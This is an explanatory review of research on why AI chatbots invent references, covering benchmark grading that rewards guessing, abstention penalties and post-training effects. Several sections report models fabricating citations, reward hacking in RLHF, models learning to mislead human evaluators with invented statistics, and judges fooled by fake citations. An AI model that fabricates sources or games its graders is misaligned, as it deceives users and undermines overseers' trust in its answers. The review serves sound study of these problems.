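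For 81 of the real papers, he had a program score how closely GPT-4.1's version resembled the true reference, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. A paper with ten times as many citations scored about 0.2 higher on average. This is the best evidence in the study that repetition helps, but it only concerns the accuracy of details in references to real papers. The analysis excludes invented papers, which have no citation count, and real papers that the model has forgotten completely.

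Niimi also compares papers above and below the median of 818 citations. On a scale from 0 for an invented reference to 2 for a correct one, the high group averaged 1.245 and the low group 0.725. These averages fit the totals only if they include all 100 references, so the 17 invented references were presumably counted as having no citations, which would put them all in the low group. Without them, the low group would average about 1.09, and most of the difference would disappear.

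GPT-4.1 learned some parts of a reference better than others. Among the 68 partly wrong references, the title and first author became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while the co-authors and journal were rarely right below about 1,000 citations. This agrees with the biomedical test, in which models often got the first author right and made up the others. Niimi thinks the difference arises because people mention titles and first authors in many places but give the remaining details mainly in reference lists. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count, and he thinks the model guesses it from when a topic was popular.

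He identifies two thresholds, one near 90 citations, where recall begins to replace invention, and one at 1,248, above which the model reproduces references almost word for word. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they come from one model and one field, and the upper one is just the lowest citation count in a cluster of very accurate references. There are also clear exceptions above it. GPT-4.1 gave a paper by Ian Goodfellow and others, which had 19,612 citations, the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and a date three years too late. The model probably mixed up similar titles, since Goodfellow and his co-authors have two famous papers with nearly identical titles and other researchers have written surveys with similar names.

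These results support the broad view that models learn rare references too thinly, but they point more to limited capacity than to singletons. A paper with 90 citations surely appeared in the training data more than once, so the singleton argument alone can't explain why a model would get it wrong. Yet GPT-4.1 continued to improve as citations rose well beyond 90. The low rate of fabrication for depression, the most heavily studied of the three disorders in the test of mental health reviews, also fits this gradual pattern.

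Niimi's figures can't show how often GPT-4.1 would have declined, because his instructions hardly allowed it. He told the model to return five papers in a fixed data format, without any explanation. It could leave a field blank if it was unsure, but it had no natural way to answer that it could supply only three papers.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

A real training corpus is too large and messy for anyone to control how often each fact appears. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton bound on small models for which they could. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a singleton.)

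Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which are simple language models that pick each item based only on the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the facts repeated, trained each model on 10,000 samples, and then had it generate 10,000 statements. The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 when no fact appeared only once in the training data to about 50 percent when every fact did.

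The bound subtracts miscalibration, which Miao and Kearns found rose along with the singleton rate. This explains why the error rate was only 50 percent, when a singleton rate of 100 percent would otherwise imply errors nearly all the time. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship, but the singleton rate alone did not predict how many errors the models made. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide because the size of the effect varied between types of model and data.

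They then trained four small transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots) on 10,000 made-up biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer of the biographies were singletons, and they also learned faster.

Miao and Kearns also made a model miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a transformer, on data with 27.65 percent singletons and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training. Hallucination fell by about 40 percent. They attribute the drop to the repetition making the model overconfident about the facts it had learned best, so that it wrote those more often and uncertain ones less often. We would expect this result if δ and the error rate trade off against each other.

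The method gave different results in other models. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of a modern chatbot, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

Repetition also seems unlikely to help someone who asks for a particular source. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models generated freely. A model can improve on that measure by writing about people it has learned about well, which doesn't help a reader who has asked about Ismail. Miao and Kearns tested specific questions separately, by having the models complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is", and T5-Small's error rate on these ended up about the same as before the repetition.

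These experiments used only facts with a simple fixed structure, and the models were tiny by current standards. The tests were also not fully independent of the theory, since the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers. The experiments are still useful because they changed the singleton rate directly, while Niimi could only compare papers that already differed in fame.

### Why the theory stops at the base model

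A model that gave the right answer to every question it had learned and wrote "I don't know" for all the rest would make no errors. This is consistent with the singleton bound, because the bound subtracts δ, which for this model is how much more often it abstains than the training text does. The text contains answers to many of the questions that the model declines, so δ would be about as large as the singleton rate, and subtracting it would bring the bound down to roughly zero.

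The theorem therefore shows only that a model can't avoid false answers while also giving answers as often as its training text does. Pretraining pushes a model to match that text. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and declines to answer anything else.

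Training text contains few abstentions about references, but Kalai and colleagues argue in the *Nature* version that adding more would not solve the problem, because their bound already allows for training data with plenty of abstentions. A model can learn from such data how often writers decline to answer, and which of the questions it has seen they declined. When it meets a new question that the text would have answered, it still has to either guess or abstain more often than the text does.

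Post-training can break the link with the training text, and apparently does to some extent. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on a multiple-choice exam differs from the kind in their theorem, so the charts are only indirect evidence. Their theorem still allows an assistant to decline when it has no source, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined in about half of its responses in the biomedical test.

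The three chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had all been through post-training. Thin learning plausibly explains why they could not recall the real title, but not why they gave a false one instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers to the binary grading used in most tests of language models, which gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

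## The view that tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance

Under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a student should never leave an exam question blank. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always taking this kind of exam. Developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so on this view they keep choosing models that guess.

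The argument's arithmetic is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much test scoring affects the chatbots people use.

### Why abstaining never wins

Suppose a test asks for the title of a dissertation, and the title a model thinks likeliest has a probability p of being right. If the model gives that title, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. A model that guesses every birthday it doesn't know will be right about once in 365 questions and still outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

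Kalai and colleagues prove this for any question and any set of beliefs about which answers the grader will accept. The number of plausible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them, so at least one must have a positive chance of scoring 1. Every abstention is strictly worse than that answer, however unsure the model is.

The proof assumes that the question has an answer the grader would accept, but a request for a study of Ismail and Abdelkader may not have one. If no such study exists and the grader gives no credit for admitting ignorance, every reply scores 0, so a model loses nothing by inventing a title. A test could fix this by counting "I know of none" as correct in such cases.

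### A penalty for errors

Some school exams discourage guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

L = t/(1 − t)

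A test meant to draw answers only when a model is more than 75 percent confident should subtract 3 points (0.75/0.25) for each error.

Take a reference that has a 10 percent chance of being right:

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for giving the reference | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 | 0 |
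| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 − 8.1 = −8.0 | 0 |

If the model can tell that its reference has only a 10 percent chance of being correct, it should give the reference under binary grading and withhold it at the other three thresholds.

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. The doubtful reference still scores 0.1 on average, but abstaining scores 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. The two versions always rank models in the same order, because subtracting t from every score in this version and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores under negative marking.

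No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's weight limit. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much.

In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 2.8 fewer fabricated references per hundred requests than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also 41.8 fewer verifiable ones. If a verifiable reference earns one point and a partial match earns none, Opus 4.8 scores higher only when each fabricated reference loses more than about 15 points, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 94 percent. So Opus 4.8, which declines more often, can score lower even under a fairly heavy penalty.

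### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two were the main leaderboard of HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download. The other two each report a single test, SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine of the ten tests on these leaderboards give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

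The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit for admitting ignorance. It uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply that contains hallucinations.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a perfectly calibrated model can still give false answers.

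The survey is good evidence that binary grading was standard on prominent leaderboards, though the sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves. They also mention exceptions. Outside its main leaderboard, HELM includes a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell.

The ten tests probably don't all encourage fabrication equally. SWE-bench gives a zero both for a failed software repair and for admitting that the repair is too hard, but learning to keep trying repairs doesn't obviously teach a model to invent book titles. The incentive seems more relevant in tests that ask for obscure facts, though none of the ten was designed to test references.

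### Two OpenAI models compared

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how accuracy can mislead. One question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. In a September 2025 post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's small models, the older o4-mini and a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before answering. The first three rows of the table give the models' percentages. The other rows apply the threshold rule's penalties to those percentages, giving points per hundred questions.

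| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −651 | −212 |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them.

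For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues ran the comparison again and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent of questions correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2 percent. For o4-mini, the figures were 20.6, 76.8 and 2.6 percent. When they added instructions to always make a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, ahead of o4-mini at 20.2, and its error rate rose to 76.7 percent.

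Per hundred questions, the instruction replaced about 62 abstentions by GPT-5-mini with 6 correct answers and 56 errors. If it didn't affect the questions the model would have answered anyway, the added guesses had roughly a 9 percent chance of being right, compared with 43 percent for the answers the model gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, but doing so lowered its ordinary accuracy score by about 6 points.

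### Telling the model the penalty

A penalty that graders apply afterwards can't affect how a model answers if the model has no information about it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the question how the test scores errors and abstentions. They want developers of the main benchmarks to adopt these rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when most other tests reward guessing.

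In February 2026 they tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models. They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If so, it returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. There is reason to expect this check to work for references too, since Naser found that citations a model repeated were much more likely to be real.

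The table shows each result without the check and then with it. Accuracy and errors are percentages, and the net score is accuracy minus errors. The error figures are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Errors, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told of a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
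| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a rubric, the check removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

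With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at all four thresholds that Kalai and colleagues tried (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9). They conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. But at a threshold of zero, where models were told to guess, they used a different check, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The original check could not have raised accuracy, because it can only replace answers with abstentions. The improvement at zero therefore comes from changing the method to suit the rubric. That is a sensible change for a developer to make, but it isn't evidence that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

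The rubric also helped without any check. Stating a 1-point penalty raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, with smaller gains for the other two models. With one exception, the models abstained more whenever the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At the two highest thresholds, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

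A drawback of the check is that it requires three model calls per question instead of one. Kalai and colleagues also concede that questions without a rubric are closer to ordinary use. Someone asking for a source on Ismail and Abdelkader is unlikely to mention a confidence threshold.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, has built a benchmark that does penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and the humanities. Models answer without search tools, and the score runs from −100 to 100:

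score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers earn no points. An error loses 1 point, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent. The prompt asks models to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to an open rubric, though "confident" is vaguer than a stated threshold.

Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points and answered 36 percent of the questions correctly. GPT-5, in a high reasoning setting, got 39 percent right and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Jackson and colleagues define this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. GPT-5 therefore answered about half of all the questions incorrectly, which gives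 a score of about −10.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best was 33 by March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with 3,000 that are harder overall, so most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

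Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Its score implies that it answers about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than two thirds of those it doesn't get right. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent implies that it gets about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 would win under binary grading, but with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

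Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It isn't among the top three by score, so it must answer fewer than half the questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues write that tests of hallucination rarely reach the main leaderboards, but AA-Omniscience is included in at least one. It is among the tests that Artificial Analysis combines into its Intelligence Index, which it uses to rank models. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index gave 6.25 percent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the same to the hallucination rate. Version 5.0.1 gives 10 percent to accuracy and 5 percent to the hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

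These weights still discourage wild guesses. If c is the share of questions a model gets right and i the share it gets wrong, the test contributes

10c + 5 × (1 − i/(1 − c))

points to the index, out of a possible 15. Working through the formula shows that an extra guess never raises this total unless it has more than a one in three chance of being right. The threshold is usually higher. It is about 59 percent for a model with 60 percent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10 percent. A reference with a 10 percent chance of being right would lower the score.

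The rest of the index gives models much less reason to abstain. A version of Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has a weight of 10 percent and still counts only correct answers. Artificial Analysis made both AA-Omniscience and the index, so the test's inclusion doesn't show that other leaderboards are following. AA-Omniscience also doesn't test references directly. Jackson and colleagues deliberately left out most questions that depend on knowing a particular source, such as questions about publishing details or page numbers.

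### From test scores to chatbots

A benchmark's scoring rule affects how a chatbot behaves only if developers act on the results. The rule is not the reward that developers use in training, so a model can take SimpleQA a thousand times without learning anything from its score. In their OpenAI post, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

The *Nature* article proposes that tests encourage guessing indirectly. Developers try many sets of training data, model designs and algorithms, and keep the ones that score well. If a method makes a model abstain more, the model's accuracy falls, and the developer may drop the method. A developer could also use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning. The threshold rule would then apply to the training itself, and each rewarded guess would make guessing more likely. But developers don't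 have to use the same scoring rule for testing and training.

There is some evidence for each step of the indirect route. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks and show that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of them. They also note that Google used accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure when it launched Gemini 3, although the designers of SimpleQA had not intended this. Their experiment confirms that a method can cut errors sharply and still lower accuracy. But they don't provide a case in which a developer rejected a method because it lowered accuracy. Nor did they train the same model under two scoring rules to see whether it turned out differently. Their experiment changed only the instructions and checks applied to finished models.

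Kalai and Ofir Nachum worked at OpenAI when the *Nature* article appeared, and Edwin Zhang had worked there before moving to another company. They probably have a good idea of how a developer chooses between models, so their statement that test scores guide the whole process deserves some weight. But OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion, because it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses.

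Two models complicate the argument that leaderboards make chatbots guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without being told to. Both companies' models are ranked on the same leaderboards as everyone else's, so the leaderboards can't be decisive.

When Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its index, VentureBeat reported hallucination rates of 88 and 85 percent for Google's two models. Google's Carbon and Argon now have rates of 11 and 4 percent. The drop is roughly what one would expect if Google had responded to the new scoring, but the questions have changed, and Google may have had other reasons to reduce hallucinations. Anthropic has had the same incentive, but its Fable 5.1 still gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it can't answer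 correctly.

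## The view that training rewards answers that look well sourced

Test scores affect a chatbot only through its developers' decisions, but rewards in post-training change it directly. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

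A hurried rater may not look up references, and a reward model usually cannot. If they favour answers that seem well sourced, they will give an invented study by Ismail and Abdelkader as much credit as a real one, and training will make such inventions more likely. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in measure, here the appearance of a source, while doing worse at the real goal.

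Suppose, for illustration, that a rater gives 1 point for an answer with a convincing reference and 0 for "I know of none". She deducts L points if she looks the reference up and finds that it doesn't exist. If she checks a share q of references, an invented one earns on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L

The expected score for an invented reference is above zero whenever q, the share of references the rater checks, is less than 1/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a caught invention. With a penalty of 3, inventing references has a positive expected score unless she checks at least a quarter of them. If she never checks, an invented title earns the full point every time, whereas a guess under binary grading earns a point only when it is right.

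### Models that learn to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that ordinary RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They trained a small Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Human evaluators, who could read the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

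After RLHF, the evaluators accepted the model's answers more often, though its accuracy had barely changed. When the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, the share of wrong answers the evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. With a reward model built for the task, it rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. In a separate programming test, the acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

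The model invented evidence even before RLHF, but those inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, evaluators found its inventions more convincing. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong choice with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. So, at least in this model, RLHF made fabrications harder to spot but didn't cause the model to start fabricating.

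Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. But the question-answering experiment tested arguments about a supplied passage, so it doesn't show whether the same training makes a model invent books and articles.

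### What raters and reward models prefer

Other research found that reward models favour confident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also marked down hedging but showed no preference for emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on identical answers with different confidence scores attached. The models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Training on such rewards would discourage a chatbot from writing that it isn't sure a study exists.

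Researchers have since designed rewards that depend on both correctness and stated confidence, but these can also favour overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses one scheme in which a model earns the highest average reward by stating its true confidence. With k = 10, the scheme's formula implies that a model with a 50 percent chance of being right loses about half as much average reward by claiming 80 percent confidence as by claiming 20 percent.

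Developers often use language models in place of human raters to judge answers, and a judge that resists confident wording can still be fooled by invented citations and scholarly jargon. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on pairs of answers. When the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one hesitant, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right one 99.0 percent of the time and Google's Gemma 4 92.8 percent. When the wrong answer instead carried invented citations and scholarly jargon, Opus 4.6 was right 78.8 percent of the time and Gemma 4 only 51.0 percent, which is close to chance.

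A warning about the bias raised these figures to 90.6 and 74.8 percent. Asking the judge to review its own verdict helped less. Opus 4.6 typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its original judgement unbiased.

Earlier tests used similar methods. For *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), researchers had a language model invent a book source from a template with a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title built from the topic's keywords, and a page number. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), by contrast, adding references to answers did not sway GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and it often marked answers down because the references were unnecessary. Those references were real, though, and the researchers just added them to the end of the answers.

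The evidence on human raters is also mixed. According to *Search Arena* (2025), users of chatbots with web search preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers who had access to the cited sources preferred answers with fewer citations. In 12,249 comparisons, having one standard deviation more citations than the competing answer lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. An equivalent advantage in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

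Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges on the same pairs. All four favoured variety more than the human raters did, but the only one trained as a reward model heavily penalised the number of citations, by 12.8 points. We therefore can't assume that reward models favour answers with more references. Both answers in every pair had citations, so the study can't show how raters would compare an invented reference with an admission that there is no source.

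### Fabrication before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the idea on references directly. He registered his predictions and analysis publicly before collecting any answers. His 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic papers and medicine, with equal numbers of three kinds:

- Known questions concern well-cited works or cases.
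- Obscure but real questions concern works or cases with 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions concern works that don't exist, which he confirmed by searching several databases.

The main analysis used 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They came from three families, each with four versions: the base model, one saved after supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples), one saved after preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers), and the final release. Each model answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 responses.

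A program looked up the citations in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged the doubtful ones. Naboulsi counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. A response without citations counted as honest.

On the obscure questions, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final versions. It also rose steeply on the other two kinds of question.

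The base models mostly gave no citations, rather than more careful ones. The base version of OLMo-2 included a citation in 5.3 percent of its responses, compared with 76.3 percent for the final version.

The timing of the rise in fabrication fits poorly with the reward-hacking account. Compared with a base model, the odds of a fabricated response were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning, and about 17 times higher after both preference optimisation and final training. Most of the rise therefore came before the models learned from anyone's preferences between answers, at a stage with no rater's score to exploit. The worked examples used in supervised fine-tuning might still teach a model to cite, perhaps because people chose examples that looked well sourced, but that is a looser explanation than reward hacking.

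### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure questions. A model can often give a real reference for a famous work, but when it can't do so for an obscure one, inventing a reference is the easiest way to make the answer look well sourced.

The results did not support this prediction. With each stage of post-training, the odds of fabrication grew only 9 percent faster on obscure questions than on known ones. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 percent slower to 21 percent faster, so the difference could be due to chance. On unanswerable questions, the odds grew more slowly than on known ones, possibly because fabrication was already more common there and had less room to rise.

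Naboulsi also ran only 12 of the 23 open-weight models he had registered, which left a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the registered size. After seeing the failed result and discovering the shortfall, he added three models from the original list under a rule he fixed before collecting their answers. The chance of detection rose to 83 percent, though it was 69 percent under the stricter threshold for testing several predictions at once. The estimate then reversed, with the odds growing about 7 percent more slowly on obscure questions than on known ones.

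The reward-hacking account arguably doesn't need this prediction, because a rater who doesn't check references would reward an invented one on any kind of question. Training might therefore produce a general rise in fabrication. But a general rise also fits other explanations, such as a model learning to answer every request in full. If the account predicts only that fabrication will rise, this study can't distinguish it from those explanations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

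### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt, from the question alone to the question plus a request for at least two academic citations. The table gives the estimated percentage of responses with a fabricated citation for the original 12 models.

| | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0 | 0.8 | −8.3 |
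| Post-trained models | 34.2 | 73.7 | +39.5 |

The changes in post-trained and base models differ by 47.8 points. Adding three models reduced the difference to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models barely changed, but the fall in base models nearly vanished because one added model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, went from 47.8 percent to 71.7 percent when asked for citations. Base models don't all respond in the same way, so the main finding is the rise after post-training.

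Post-trained models fabricate more often when asked for citations, and the length of their answers can't account for the difference. Because a request for citations might produce longer answers, with more room for mistakes, Naboulsi tested a third prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. The models fabricated in 45.5 percent of these responses, compared with 73.8 percent when he asked for citations (the averages here use slightly different weights from the table).

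The number of citations explains much more. A response counts as fabricated if even one citation is fake, so giving more citations automatically raises the fabrication rate. If each citation had an independent 40 percent chance of being fake, a response with one citation would count as fabricated 40 percent of the time, and a response with two, 64 percent. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations in the 15-model analysis, the odds ratio comparing base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the two effects, because asking for citations produces more of them.

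The fourth prompt told models to say so if they weren't certain that a source existed. Across the 12 models, 31.9 percent of responses to this prompt included at least one citation, compared with 67.7 percent when models were given only the question.

### The internal probe and the preference model

Naboulsi also examined whether a model's internal state differs when it writes a fabricated citation. He used probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers inside the network as it processes text. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones did no better than chance on citations. A probe trained on real and fabricated citations did much better when tested on citations from other questions. Given one real and one fabricated citation, it ranked them correctly 88.6 percent of the time. A measure of question difficulty did barely better than chance, so difficulty doesn't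 seem to explain the result.

He had planned to run the main test on a model with 70 billion parameters, but had the resources to run only a compressed model with 8 billion. Fabricated and real citations left different traces in that model, but the result doesn't show that the model can use the difference to withhold a false reference, or that it invents references deliberately.

In the last experiment, Naboulsi tested whether a preference model that never checks references would favour post-trained models. He built it from only four features: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. He trained it on responses from two model families and tested it on the third. It preferred the final model's response to the base model's 85.8 percent of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6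 percent, and almost every pair was a tie. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and their scholarly appearance added almost nothing.

This shows that a crude reward for citing would favour the models that fabricate more, but it is weak evidence about the rewards that developers use. Half of the training responses came from post-trained models, and the preference model apparently learned to recognise these, so it may have learned what post-trained output looks like rather than what people prefer. The reward model that Hou and colleagues tested would have discouraged citing, since it gave answers lower scores for having more citations.

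### How reliable the measurements are

Naboulsi did the study alone and paid for it himself. To check the automated judge, he labelled citations by hand without seeing its verdicts. Nobody else labelled them, so we can't tell how much the labels depend on his interpretation of the rules.

In a sample of 150 citations with extra fabrications, the automated process found 78 percent of the fabrications he had identified, and 78 percent of the citations it called fabricated were fabricated. He had originally planned to trust any citation that the databases confirmed, but a hand check found that 8 of 20 such citations were fabricated. He then had the judge re-examine 6,852 of them and reported the results with and without this correction. Both effects remain without it, but they are much smaller. The difference between base and post-trained models falls from 47.8 points to 33.5, and the gap between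 asking for citations and asking for length falls from 28.4 points to 12.6.

The judge also changed after about 16,500 of its 31,980 verdicts. It began to search less, and the share of citations it called fabricated rose from 36.9 to 49.1 percent. Its searching later returned to normal, but the share was still 49.8 percent, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. He found no sign that the change affected some stages of training more than others. The evidence on whether it affected some prompts more than others was mixed. A comparison across time periods found no significant difference, but a comparison based on how much the judge had searched found one, mainly for the prompt that encouraged models to admit uncertainty. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

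The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and Naboulsi never ran his planned comparison with closed commercial models. His results may not apply to the leading chatbots, which can behave quite differently when they lack a source.

### Obedience as a rival explanation

Naboulsi himself raises the main rival explanation, which is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model trained this way will supply two citations when asked, and will make them up if it can't recall any, even if no rater ever rewarded a false reference. The prompt that asked for longer answers rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following.

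Much of the evidence fits this view. Fabrication rose most during supervised fine-tuning, which teaches models to respond to requests. Models gave fewer citations when the prompt encouraged them to admit uncertainty, and in Naser's control condition they gave no detectable citations when told not to cite.

Models can also follow the explicit rules of a request while giving references that can't be verified. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked models for five references on each of 144 questions, with and without a limit on publication dates. With the limit, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that they could verify fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent, but only 1.5 percent of its references broke the date rule. GPT-4o's share fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent, and it almost never broke the rule. The limit favoured recent papers, which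 models probably know less well. That may explain why they failed to find real references, but not why they still supplied the full number.

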